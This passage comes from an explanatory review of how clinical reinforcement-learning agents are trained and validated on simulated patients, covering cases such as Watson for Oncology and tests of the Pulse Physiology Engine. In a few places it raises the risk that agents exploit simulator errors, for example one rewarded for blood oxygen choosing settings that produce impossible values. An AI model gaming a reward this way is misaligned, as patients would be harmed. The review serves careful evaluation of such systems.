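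Explanations of the advice do not seem to help much. Nagendran and colleagues report eye-tracking data for 19 of these doctors in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024). The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look appreciably more at the explanations beside it, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. An earlier experiment with 86 doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that seeing the AI Clinician's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour, and that adding an explanation made no substantial difference.

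Other specialties have had worse results. The same paper cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

Human control worked much better with the guidewire. When clinicians in the study by Fischer and colleagues could hand control to the agent and take it back at any time, the wire reached its target in 97% of runs. Most participants could see a wrong turn on the X-ray and correct it, whereas a clinician who gives too much fluid gets no immediate warning and may never learn that a smaller volume would have been better. But the agent did not clearly improve the results, since participants succeeded in 95% of runs when they controlled the robot themselves and in 100% when they held the wire by hand. When the agent pushed the wire forward and the clinician could only rotate it, success fell to 38%, because the agent sometimes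 trapped the wire in the wrong branch.

### Testing in stages

A hospital can reduce the risk by introducing an agent gradually. The first stage is often *shadow mode*, in which the agent makes recommendations from current patients' data but the treating staff do not see them. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes such a plan for two NHS trusts, where clinicians would see the recommendations in a later stage. The study protocol, Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, covers four intensive-care units. Its stated aim was to confirm that the software was robust and technically reliable in real time.

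Shadow mode can reveal faulty data connections, impossible doses and large disagreements with current practice. It cannot show what the agent's doses would have done, because patients receive the doses their clinicians choose. In XP1, off-duty clinicians reviewed batches of data. They would be no more able than the agent to notice a weak heart that nobody had recorded, although a doctor at the bedside might notice it.

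In the follow-up study, the system runs in real time on computers beside real patients in four units, according to the registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. Clinicians' reactions at this stage can show whether they would use the advice. Showing that the advice saves lives would require comparing patients whose clinicians receive it with similar patients whose clinicians do not, preferably with patients assigned to the two groups at random.

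Festor and colleagues cite a failure that staged testing caught elsewhere in medicine, where an alert for acute kidney injury performed well on past data but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it in a randomised trial. Their earlier safety paper describes the trial more cautiously, as showing possible harm in some contexts. Developers had not trained the alert on simulated patients, so this was not a simulator gap. But the case shows that a trial can reveal a problem that was not apparent in past data, and that some patients may be exposed to the problem before it is detected.

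### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology reached hospitals on a much larger scale than any agent described so far. IBM developed the software, which recommended cancer treatments, with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The medical news site STAT obtained parts of two internal presentations from mid-2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. Its article, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), reports that Norden largely blamed the software's poor advice on its training.

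The training cases were "synthetic", meaning doctors had made up the patients. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and one or two doctors supplied the recommended treatments for each cancer. According to the presentations, nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases were enough. In one example, the software recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal bleeding.

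Watson was trained on invented written cases that did not simulate patients' responses to treatment, so it had no simulated outcomes to exploit as a reinforcement learning agent might. It learned which treatments a few doctors would choose for such cases. Its mistakes could have come from unrealistic cases, those doctors' preferences or the software itself. The presentations criticised all three, but STAT's account does not show how much each contributed to the mistakes.

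Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases. It said the project had begun with historical patients in 2014, but old records did not always reflect the newest standards of care. It added that synthetic cases could represent groups of real patients and include treatments that few of them had received. The argument is reasonable, and some experts told STAT that such cases could work if they were representative, but nobody quoted in the article offered evidence that they were.

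The evaluation was also weak. IBM and its partners had published studies of how often Watson agreed with cancer specialists. Norden said in his presentations that the design of these studies made negative findings unlikely. Even close agreement with specialists would not show that patients did better.

News reports differed on whether patients were harmed. STAT wrote that the documents did not mention any patient being harmed, and Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came from system testing and had not been given to a real patient. In *Fortune*, Morris (2018) restated this as no patients having been harmed, and Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, reported that no patients had died as a result of the advice. Both claims go further than the evidence, because the documents were internal slides about the product's accuracy, not the results of a search for injured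 patients.

IBM told STAT that it had improved the software using feedback from hospitals and had issued 11 updates in the past year, including national treatment guidelines. The product was then used at 230 hospitals. IBM told *Fortune* that the claims were not an accurate or timely picture. In August 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, published a longer reply after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM's clients and partners had halted or reduced more than a dozen cancer projects. Healthcare Innovation reprinted his statement in *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018). Kelly said that research and doctors' feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped specialists make better decisions, and that IBM's three cancer tools had reached 84,000 patients. He did not discuss the synthetic cases in the reprinted statement.

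Doctors noticed many of the problems. A doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that the product was unusable for most cases, and Norden drew on complaints like this in his presentations. Human review evidently worked to some extent, but only after hospitals had bought the product.

### Trials with good results

Some agents developed with simulated patients have gone on to treat real people without apparent trouble. The UVA/Padova simulator, which US regulators accepted in place of animal tests, has helped developers prepare insulin controllers for supervised human trials. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes RL-DITR, an agent that adjusts insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. Its developers used hospital records to fit a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin, trained the agent's policy through interaction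 with that model, and then used it with patients.

The developers first compared RL-DITR's doses with those of physicians, including in a blinded review. They then ran a trial with 16 patients, whose average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, which met the target set in advance.

The trial had no control group. People with high glucose often improve when hospital staff adjust their insulin and monitor them closely, so some or all of the fall in glucose might have happened without the agent. The trial was also too small to measure rare harm well. If the agent's advice caused a serious problem in 1 patient in 20, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 patients in a trial had one. The result makes a large, obvious fault in the policy less likely and justifies a bigger trial.

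Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth, involves much lower stakes. Its agent decides before each morning and evening brushing whether to send a prompt, and it keeps learning from how people brush. The developers tested versions of the learning algorithm in a testbed built from earlier brushing data, then used the one they chose in a registered clinical trial.

The earlier data came from people who had received no prompts, so the developers had to assume how much a prompt would change brushing. The testbed could show whether an algorithm would learn well if that assumption were true, but it gave no independent forecast of the benefit to compare with the trial's results. Running the trial successfully therefore supports using the testbed to choose an algorithm, but provides little evidence that its simulated people were accurate. Even if they were inaccurate, the agent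 could do little harm, since its worst possible errors were sending an unwanted message or failing to send a useful one.

### How much harm is documented

None of these cases includes a documented patient injury traced to a gap between simulated and real patients. The Watson documents describe unsafe recommendations but no resulting injury. The AI Clinician's published safety studies used past records, written cases and a mannequin. The guidewire agent failed in plastic arteries. The kidney alert may have harmed patients, but it did not come from a simulator.

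The concern therefore rests mainly on inference. Researchers have measured large performance gaps in tests without patients, as with the guidewire and Bean and colleagues' simulated users, and have shown that doctors sometimes accept dangerous advice. But no study has followed an error from a simulator to a patient's outcome, probably mainly because few such agents have treated anyone. The developers of SepsisAgent, ICU-Sepsis and the dementia-care agent all rule out clinical use, so for most current systems the argument stops at the fourth step.

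The absence of documented harm is only partly reassuring, because such harm is hard to detect. Septic shock kills so many patients that a doctor who loses one cannot tell whether a different volume of fluid would have saved that person. If an agent's errors raised mortality from 40% to 45%, a randomised trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial alone would not show whether the simulator was the cause. Investigators would also need a record of what the agent recommended, what the patient received and what the simulator had predicted for that dose.

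## Comparing simulated with recorded patients

Harm from a simulator's errors is hard to trace once a policy is in use, so developers try to find the errors beforehand, usually by comparing simulated patients with recorded ones. Some of these comparisons are much stricter than others, but a simulator can pass any of them and still mislead an agent.

### Six checks, in rough order of strength

A developer can mix real and simulated charts and ask clinicians which are which. A score near 50% means the clinicians are guessing. Clinicians quickly notice impossible events, but a small test can miss common flaws. Suppose 50 of 100 charts are simulated and 10 of those contain an obvious mistake. A clinician who calls those 10 simulated and the rest real will be right about 60 charts, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A program that just replayed old charts would also pass this test.

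The next check compares one variable at a time using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, over all possible thresholds, between the shares of real and simulated values below the threshold. If 30% of real lactate values are below 2 but 42% of simulated ones are, the statistic is at least 0.12. This check can reveal that simulated patients are too healthy or too alike. The size of the statistic matters more than its p-value, because even trivial differences are statistically significant in a large dataset. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, used the test on two intensive-care databases and found a difference of only 0.035 for heart rate, with a p-value below 0.001. Because the check ignores relationships between variables, a simulator that shuffled each variable's real values among patients would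 have a statistic of zero, even though a patient in shock might now have a normal lactate.

Correlations between variables would reveal the shuffling, and correlations between successive readings show whether values change at a realistic pace. But two very different simulators can both have a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings. In the first, lasting differences between patients account for half the variance in blood pressure, and the rest is new noise at every step. In the second, all patients have the same long-run average, and each reading keeps half of the previous reading's deviation from that average, plus new noise. An agent would gain from learning each patient's usual blood pressure only in the first simulator.

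A developer can tell the two simulators apart by comparing the variance of patients' averages with the average variance within each patient. Over a long stay, differences between patients account for half the variance in the first simulator and almost none in the second. But a simulator could match both variances in the recorded data and still give every patient the same response to a drug.

One-step prediction tests the simulator on people whose records it has never seen. The developer supplies a patient's history and actual treatment and compares the predicted next value with the recorded one. If the simulator gives a mean $\hat\mu_t$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_t^2$ for each value $y_t$, a useful statistic is

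$$U = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(y_t-\hat\mu_t)^2}{\hat\sigma_t^2}.$$

It should be close to 1, and a higher value means the simulator is too confident. Slowly changing measurements make this check easy to pass. If adjacent blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.95, a simulator that just repeats the current reading explains 90% of the variance in the next one, even though its simulated treatments have no effect.

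That simulator would fail if run for a whole stay, because its patients don't change, while real patients recover or get worse. For this last check, the developer starts from a patient's first measurements, applies the recorded treatments and simulates the stay many times. *Coverage* is the share of real measurements that fall inside the range containing 95% of the simulated ones. The ranges also need to be narrow, because a simulator can achieve good coverage by giving every patient the range for the whole population. The check covers only treatments that patients received, so the simulator in the fluid example would still pass.

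### Earlier data and assumed effects in a toothbrushing app

Developers of health apps often have little data, and none on the action they want to test. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer guidelines for this situation in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, using the toothbrushing app Oralytics as their example. They recommend first building a base simulator that copies the existing data as closely as possible, then comparing its averages and variances with the real ones. Developers then create variants of the simulator to reflect their concerns, such as habits changing during the study. Where the data contain no examples of an action, experts suggest a plausible range of effects.

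The Oralytics data came from 32 people who used a toothbrush with sensors for 28 days and received no messages. A single model for everyone produced too little variation between and within users, so Trella and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. For each person, they tried three types of model and kept the one whose average predictions had the smallest error. The table compares the real users with the version of the simulator in which habits stay stable.

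| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Missed brushing sessions | 37.7% | 40.3% |
| Average duration when they brushed (seconds) | 137.8 | 131.3 |
| Variance of durations when they brushed | 2,327 | 2,393 |
| Variance between users' averages | 1,416 | 1,699 |
| Average variance within a user | 1,161 | 1,406 |

The last two variances are about 20% too high, but the match is otherwise fairly close. The same models did much worse on a stricter check. For sessions in which people brushed, $U$ averaged 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.3). (The paper's printed formula divides by the variance twice, which looks like a misprint.) The squared errors were therefore more than three times as large as the models predicted, even on the data Trella and colleagues used to fit them.

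One likely reason is that 14 of the 32 models used a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. For someone who averages 130 seconds, this gives a standard deviation of only about 11 seconds. Trella and colleagues added the other two types of model because they had noticed that this type varied too little for some users. But they chose between types by the error in the predicted mean, which doesn't measure whether the predicted spread is right. An algorithm can detect the effect of a message more easily when simulated users vary too little, so it may seem to learn faster than it would with real people.

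To add messages to the simulator, the team assumed that a message would affect brushing no more than ordinary influences such as the time of day or the previous day's brushing, and that its effect would vary between users about as much as theirs do. They then tested six learning algorithms in four environments, with stable or changing habits and with shared or individual message effects. A linear model that pooled all users' data did best in all four, both on average and on a measure of how the worst-off users fared, which supports choosing it.

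None of the matching checks tests the effect of a message. Based on the figures in the table, simulated users would brush for roughly 80 seconds per session without messages, counting missed sessions as zero. With the best algorithm, they brushed for 101 to 109 seconds when habits were stable, and the whole improvement comes from the effect that the simulation assumes messages have. Real messages might do nothing, help different people or stop working after a week.

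Testing a range of effects protects only against errors within that range. In the four environments, the effect of a message can depend on the day of the study, but not on how many messages the person has already received, so an algorithm that sent too many messages would not perform worse for it in simulation. The team chose algorithms that ignore a message's delayed effects because there was too little data to learn them, and it could not use these environments to measure how much that choice might hurt performance.

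Reusing the data caused another problem. In early simulations, the team gave some algorithms priors based on the same 32 people whose data had been used to build the simulator, so these algorithms did well without having to learn much.

### A physical-activity simulator over 12 and 36 weeks

*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes preparations for ADAPT, a trial planned for autumn 2026 with cardiac rehabilitation patients. The preparations used data from another trial, in which an app sent activity suggestions at random. ADAPT's agent will decide twice a day, except on Sundays, whether to suggest activity. The agent's goal is to improve how people feel about being active, measured by a weekly survey.

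The researchers fitted the simulator to data from 28 of the 43 people who completed the earlier trial's 12-week active phase. They excluded eight people with too little data and seven whose feelings about exercise were persistently very positive. When they used the earlier trial to set an algorithm's prior, they left out the data of the person it was about to treat, which avoids part of the problem in the Oralytics simulations.

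Liu and colleagues checked the simulator by running it 100 times for each participant over weeks 2 to 12, using the suggestions that person had received. At each time point, they took the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated values. The table shows the share of real measurements inside these ranges, averaged over participants.

| Measurement | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Weekly feelings about being active | 92.7% |
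| Steps in the four hours after a decision | 89.9% |
| Daily anticipated feelings about activity | 93.8% |
| Use of the app, tracker and daily survey | 97.7% |

Even a perfect simulator would score about 93% on the first three rows, because percentiles estimated from 100 runs give ranges that are slightly too narrow. Coverage for feelings is therefore about right, and coverage for steps is a little low. The simulator reproduced each person's usual level and broad trend better than sudden changes and extreme values. It would probably do worse with new participants, because the researchers tested it on the same data they used to fit it. Two of the 28 participants answered the weekly survey only once in those 11 weeks, so their simulated feelings are based largely on other people's data.

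The highest figure in the table is the least informative. It averages three yes-or-no measurements, such as whether the person wore the tracker that day. If the answer is yes in half the runs, the simulated range includes both yes and no, so it always contains the recorded answer. A simulator that tossed a fair coin would therefore score 100%. The average predicted probability was within 2 percentage points of the true rate for every participant, which is better evidence, but it shows only how often something happened, not when. For one participant, who completed 55.8% of the daily surveys, the model's average squared error was 0.244, only slightly below the 0.247 that would result from predicting 55.8% every day.

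Liu and colleagues also examined the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. If a model has captured how feelings change, one week's residual should not help to predict the next. The correlation between consecutive residuals was negative in all 21 participants for whom they could report it, ranging from −0.02 to −0.73. People who felt better than predicted one week tended to feel worse than predicted the next. Short series tend to give slightly negative correlations anyway, but rarely in every participant, so the model may carry too much of one week's score into the next.

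The researchers dealt with this by giving the simulated errors the same week-to-week correlation as each person's residuals. The trajectories then look more realistic, but the correlation remains unexplained and might change if an agent sent suggestions differently.

The earlier trial randomised its suggestions, so it provides good evidence about their effects, but measuring coverage makes little use of that evidence. Suppose a suggestion raises the number of steps by a tenth of a standard deviation and a simulator omits this effect. If the simulator is otherwise perfect and its ranges are exact, coverage after a suggestion falls only from 95.0% to 94.9%, even though an agent trained in that simulator would have no reason to send suggestions.

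ADAPT will also last 36 weeks, three times as long as the earlier trial's active phase. Liu and colleagues simulated 8,400 trajectories of that length under three policies, and all the values were finite. But the simulator cuts off continuous values at set limits, mostly the range seen in the earlier trial, so this mainly shows that the program runs. For two participants, some values clustered at the limits. The researchers had no records to compare with the simulations for weeks 13 to 36, when people are likely to tire of suggestions. However, frequent suggestions can make the app seem less useful in their simulator, which was not possible in the Oralytics environments.

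The comparison of algorithms was repeated with weaker and stronger effects. Only one version did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was clear only when the effects were strong.

### Ventilator patients whose outcomes can be traced

Chang and Kuo built a simulator of patients on ventilators in which every response can be traced to specific real patients. Each hour, the agent sets the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's breathing rate. The simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in hospital records, based on age, sex, earlier settings and the last three hours of heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen. It keeps the moments when clinicians chose the same settings as the agent, and uses what happened next to those patients to set the simulated response. If none of the 100 match, it flags the action as anomalous and ends the run.

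To compare simulated with real patients, Chang and Kuo used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $K$ measures how similar two patients' trajectories are and a bar means the average over pairs, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{K}_{\text{real, real}} + \overline{K}_{\text{sim, sim}} - 2\,\overline{K}_{\text{real, sim}}.$$

The statistic is near zero if real and simulated trajectories have the same distribution. The new simulator scored 0.228 when a policy based on clinicians' recorded choices set the ventilator. Health Gym, an earlier generator based on a neural network, scored almost as well, at 0.236, even though its patients' ages fluctuated during their stay. A clinician would notice that at once, so expert judgement remains useful even alongside a much more demanding statistic.

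Chang and Kuo also compared single steps. Their method did best for combinations of patient and settings that appeared in the training records. A neural network was slightly better for unseen combinations, which agents will often try when looking for improvements.

If a clinician can trace a simulated response to recorded patients, they can question the evidence for it. In this simulator, most of the trained agents got about 95% of the most severely ill test patients to meet the guidelines for coming off the ventilator, compared with 39% under the clinicians' policy. One guideline requires adequate blood oxygen while the machine supplies no more than 50% oxygen, and the agent controls that percentage. Clinicians tend to turn the oxygen down when a patient is recovering, so the matching patients may have done well because they were already getting better. An agent could then learn to turn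 the oxygen down too early. A clinician could check those patients' charts for signs of this and see whether the response came from forty patients or one, whereas a neural network's prediction doesn't come with comparable records to check.

Tracing a response does not correct it, and a reviewer will not find the reason for a clinician's choice if it is missing from the chart. The simulator also always finds 100 nearest moments, even if none closely resembles the patient. It has 368,169 training examples for an estimated 50 trillion possible observations, although many of those would never occur in a living person. Chang and Kuo acknowledge that the data are sparse and that the simulator may flag rare but valid treatments. They leave validation with clinicians to future work, so it is unclear how many errors reviewers would catch in practice.

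### How much evidence a simulator needs

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for deciding how much checking a medical device simulation needs. ASME's *Modeling and Simulation* explains that the evidence for a model should match how much a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) extended this approach in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

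Under the guidance, a developer starts with a specific question about the real world, such as whether an implant will crack under the heaviest expected load. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The developer then states how the model will help answer the question and assesses the risk. The risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the harm a wrong decision could cause, which ranges from inconvenience to death. According to the FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), a model has little influence if animal tests will also inform the decision, but great influence if software simulates a patient and its output alone determines the treatment.

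When the risk is higher, developers need more rigorous evidence, such as tests on a statistically meaningful number of samples instead of one. The FDA recommends that developers present their plan before collecting the evidence, then judge afterwards whether the results support the intended use.

V&V 40 assumes that engineers can test a model against controlled experiments on a laboratory bench. The FDA's guidance recognises eight kinds of evidence, which Pathmanathan (2024) lists in the webinar's slides. They include comparisons with data from animals or individual patients, and comparisons of a virtual cohort with population data. The cohort comparison resembles the comparison of averages and variances for Oralytics.

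By this reasoning, a simulator used to choose a toothbrushing algorithm needs only modest evidence, while one used to set doses for sepsis patients needs far more, including evidence about doses that clinicians rarely give.

The guidance applies to models based on physical or physiological principles and excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models. Among the simulators used to train agents, the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator and the Pulse Physiology Engine are therefore the type it covers, but ICU-Sepsis, Chang and Kuo's simulator, SepsisAgent's network and language-model patients are not. In a hybrid such as MedGym, the guidance would apply only to the physiological equations.

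AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, objected to a similar restriction in the draft. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, AdvaMed told the FDA to consider models by context instead of type. This argument is strong for agents, because training can exploit errors in equations as well as in neural networks.

Training an agent is also not among the uses the FDA described in its webinar, which were testing a device, simulating a patient inside a device's software, running virtual trials and providing tools for many devices. The guidance is meant to be general, so it would presumably apply if a company submitted results from a physiological simulator as evidence for an insulin agent. Its requirements are less clear if the company had used the simulator only to train the agent and the evidence came from elsewhere. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical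 trials* (2023) adapted the existing approach for virtual trials because they had no guidance at the time, and someone could do the same for training.

An engineer can identify the heaviest load on an implant before testing begins. This step would be hard to adapt to clinical agents, because a developer does not know which doses the simulator has to get right until training has produced a policy. The developer would then have to check the simulator again wherever that policy departs from what clinicians do.

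## Testing what a simulator says about treatments

For treatments that clinicians rarely gave, hospital records can sometimes prove a simulator wrong, but they cannot prove it right without further assumptions.

### Why records cannot certify a simulator

Suppose a hospital's records show that 60 of 100 similar patients received a drug and 48 of those 60 survived. If all 100 had received it, survival could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%, depending on how many of the other 40 would have survived on the drug. A simulator that predicts 88% could therefore be exactly right or up to 40 points too high, and the records can't show which.

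Cornish and colleagues prove that if some patients did not receive a course of treatment, even unlimited records cannot determine, without further assumptions, what outcomes it would have produced in the whole group. Tests on such records therefore cannot certify that a simulator is interventionally correct, meaning right about outcomes under every course of action. The result is standard in causal inference but seems to be less well known among people who build digital twins. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, distinguishes this problem from statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as the number of patients grows.

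A developer can draw stronger conclusions by assuming no hidden confounding, meaning that clinicians chose treatments using only recorded information and chance. Among patients with the same record, the 60 who received the drug would then be a fair sample of all 100, and survival on the drug would be about 80% for the whole group. Cornish and colleagues show that this assumption holds automatically when the recorded state and the action fully determine the next state, as they may in some engineering problems. A patient's record and treatment don't fully determine what happens next, and clinicians usually know things that the chart leaves out.

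Randomisation makes the assumption true by design. If a trial gave the drug to 500 randomly chosen patients and 80% survived, the 95% confidence interval for survival among all such patients would run from about 76.5% to 83.5%. A developer could reject a simulator whose prediction fell outside that interval. But a trial tests only the treatments it assigns. With 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour, there are 390,625 possible courses over four hours, and even a very large trial would try most of them at most once. To check the rest, a developer would have to assume something about how responses to different doses are related.

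### Worst-case bounds

Records can still rule out some predictions. In 1990 the econometrician Charles Manski published a method that replaces each unseen outcome with the worst and then the best it could have been. If a share $p$ of a group received a treatment and a share $m$ of those patients survived, then survival if everyone had received it must satisfy

$$pm \;\le\; \text{survival} \;\le\; pm + (1-p).$$

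The lower limit assumes that all the other patients would have died on the treatment, and the upper limit that they would all have survived. With $p = 0.6$ and $m = 0.8$, the limits are 48% and 88%. These records refute a simulator's prediction of 93%, however the clinicians decided whom to treat. They are consistent with a prediction of 70%, but also with 50% or 85%.

The limits are $1-p$ apart, here 40 points, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that gap. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on such limits without adding an assumption. For example, a developer might assume that the untreated patients' survival on the drug would have been within 10 points of the treated patients' 80%. The limits would then be 76% and 84%, and the records would also refute a prediction of 70%, provided the 10-point assumption holds.

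The worst-case test would miss the error in the fluid example. Half of those patients received a large volume and 90% of them survived, so survival with a large volume for everyone must lie between 45% and 95%. The simulator's prediction of 90% falls within that range and passes, although the true figure is 65%. A simulator that reproduces the records exactly will always pass, because the same records could have come from a hospital with no hidden confounding, where the simulator would be right. The test is therefore more useful for simulators built from physiological equations than for networks that have learned to match the records.

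### Courses of several treatments

Developers often want to check predictions about a group that forms only after treatment has started, such as patients who still have low blood pressure after an hour of fluid and then receive a vasopressor. If a patient never received the fluid, nobody knows whether their blood pressure would have stayed low, and therefore whether they belong in the group. Manski's method does not cover this case, but Cornish and colleagues extend it by counting every such patient as a possible member.

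Suppose 80 of 100 patients receive fluid in the first hour, and 50 of the 80 still have low blood pressure. Of those 50, 40 then receive a vasopressor, and 30 of the 40 survive. The 10 who did not receive a vasopressor belong to the group, but we don't know whether they would have survived with one. The 20 who received no fluid might also belong. Counting the 30 patients with unknown outcomes as deaths gives a survival rate of 30 out of 70, or 43%, and counting them as survivors gives 60 out of 70, or 86%. The true rate lies between these limits, whichever of the 20 patients belong to the group.

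In general, the distance between the limits is $1-q$ times the measurement's possible range, where $q$ is the share of the counted patients who followed the whole course. Here $q$ is 40/70. This share falls quickly as a course gets longer. If 90% of the remaining patients follow the course at each of 20 decisions, only 12% complete it, and the limits on survival are 88 percentage points apart, so almost any prediction would pass. An agent that departs from usual care will often choose courses that even fewer patients completed, so the test is weakest where the agent most needs checking.

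Choosing the group carefully can narrow the limits, because a course of treatment that is rare overall may be common among patients in a particular condition. In the example, if only patients whose blood pressure stayed low received fluid and then a vasopressor, the limits would be 43 points apart for that group and 60 points apart for all 100 patients.

### Testing Pulse against sepsis records

Cornish and colleagues applied this method to the Pulse Physiology Engine using data from the first four hours of intensive care for 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. They chose 583 patients at random and used only those patients' records to decide which predictions to test. They then tested the predictions on the other 11,094 patients to avoid the bias of picking predictions that already look wrong in the test data.

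Each prediction concerned one measurement, such as sodium, after a particular course of hourly fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers grouped patients by sex, age and whether the measurement had been above or below its median at each hour. They kept the 721 combinations that occurred at least once among the 583 patients. For each combination, they tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was at least the lower limit and that it was at most the upper limit, making 1,442 hypotheses in all. They ran Pulse 26,115 times, starting each run with data from a real patient.

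Unlike survival, sodium has no natural minimum or maximum, so the researchers cut off each measurement at the 20th and 80th percentiles of the values observed in the matching patients among the 583. The test can therefore miss errors that affect only extreme values.

Both the limits and Pulse's averages come from finite samples, so each needs a margin for chance. The researchers used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution within a fixed range. For a survival rate estimated from $n$ patients, the margin is

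$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of wrongly rejecting a correct simulator. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,000 patients, it is 4.3 points. In the earlier example, the upper limit of 88% could then be as high as 92.3%, and a simulated rate of 93% from 1,000 runs could really be 88.7%. The ranges overlap, so this sample is too small to refute the simulator. About 3,000 real patients and 3,000 simulated ones would be enough.

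Testing many predictions requires more evidence for each. If Pulse were correct, testing 1,442 hypotheses at the 5% level could produce up to 72 false rejections on average. The researchers used Holm's method, which keeps the probability of any false rejection below 5% by holding the most significant result to a threshold of 0.05/1,442. At that threshold, refuting the prediction of 93% would take nearly 8,800 patients of each kind.

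Even so, 85 hypotheses were rejected. The table lists the measurements with at least one rejection. The bootstrap column uses narrower but only approximate margins, which the researchers estimated by resampling the data.

| Measurement | Hypotheses | Rejected | Rejected with bootstrap | Starting value in Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 47 | Default |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 46 | Default |
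| Potassium | 94 | 13 | 33 | Default |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 43 | Default |
| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 44 | Default |
| Glucose | 96 | 5 | 19 | Default |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 70 | 3 | 13 | Default |
| Bicarbonate | 90 | 2 | 8 | Default |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 8 | Patient's own |

At most half the hypotheses about a measurement can fail, because an average cannot be both too low and too high. With the bootstrap, half of them failed for chloride, calcium and skin temperature, which means Pulse was wrong about these measurements in every group and under every course tested. The errors for any one measurement were also consistently in the same direction.

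The last column of the table suggests that much of the error may have been present before the first dose. The version of Pulse in the study let users set a patient's age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but started everything else at default values. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that users could not set. The failure rate was 9.4% for hypotheses about those measurements and 0.4% for the rest.

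Pulse still failed the test fairly, since a correct simulator would reproduce the sodium levels found among patients of the same age, weight and heart rate. But a developer might need to correct the starting values rather than the equations for fluids. An error of the same size under every treatment would also do less damage to an agent, because it might not change which treatment looks best. The way the researchers ran Pulse could also have contributed to the failure, since they gave each virtual patient the median dose in the chosen range and had every patient eat, drink and urinate in the third hour.

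The test had little power for heavy treatment. Patients received neither fluid nor a vasopressor in 36% of the recorded hours and no vasopressor in 86%. They received the highest dose range of both in only 1.6%. The limits for such doses will be too wide to refute much unless the test uses a group in which heavy treatment is common.

Rarity also explains why simply comparing Pulse's averages with the records can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, simulated bicarbonate was fairly close to the recorded average, but the course was common enough for narrow limits to refute the prediction after the first hour. In another, the averages were further apart, but the limits were wide and did not refute the prediction. A developer who looked only at the size of the difference would have trusted Pulse more in the first case, where its prediction was refuted.

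### A map of where Pulse is stable

A simulator has to run properly before anyone can compare it with patients. Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes in the Pulse Physiology Engine*, tested this for simulated patients on a ventilator. They varied seven inputs, including heart rate, blood pressure, the volume of each breath and the oxygen concentration. They repeated the same set of inputs for healthy lungs and three severities of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure, in one male and one female body, for a total of 1,280 runs.

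An automatic check flagged runs in which Pulse rejected a setting, failed to finish, produced an implausible value or did not settle to a steady state. Pulse rejected no settings, but 126 runs produced implausible values and 530 did not settle. In 20 runs the solver, which works out the equations, failed completely. Of the 1,280 runs, 663 (51.8%) had no flags, and some had more than one.

All 20 solver failures were in the male body and came from only eight combinations of inputs, mostly at the extremes. Pulse calculates blood volume from weight, which gave the male body 4,803 ml and the female body 3,996 ml. When the researchers reran the failed cases with 4,400 ml, all 20 finished, although eight still had another flag. But the male body is not generally less stable, since with mid-range inputs and gradually increasing lung damage, the solver failed in 19 of 100 female runs and 14 of 100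 male runs, all within a narrow band of severe disease.

Some flags do not indicate an error. In about a fifth of runs, the volume of air delivered kept changing from breath to breath. Nanini and colleagues found this consistent with a patient breathing out of step with the ventilator, which happens in real intensive care. Setting a fixed pressure to trigger each breath removed most of the variation, because the delivery of each breath then depended less on the patient's simulated effort.

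Other flags point to serious faults. The researchers reran 44 simulations of healthy lungs on pure oxygen for longer, and in three of them the oxygen pressure in the blood settled above 1,400 mmHg. That is impossible at sea level, where atmospheric pressure is 760 mmHg. An agent rewarded for raising blood oxygen could learn to choose settings that produce these values.

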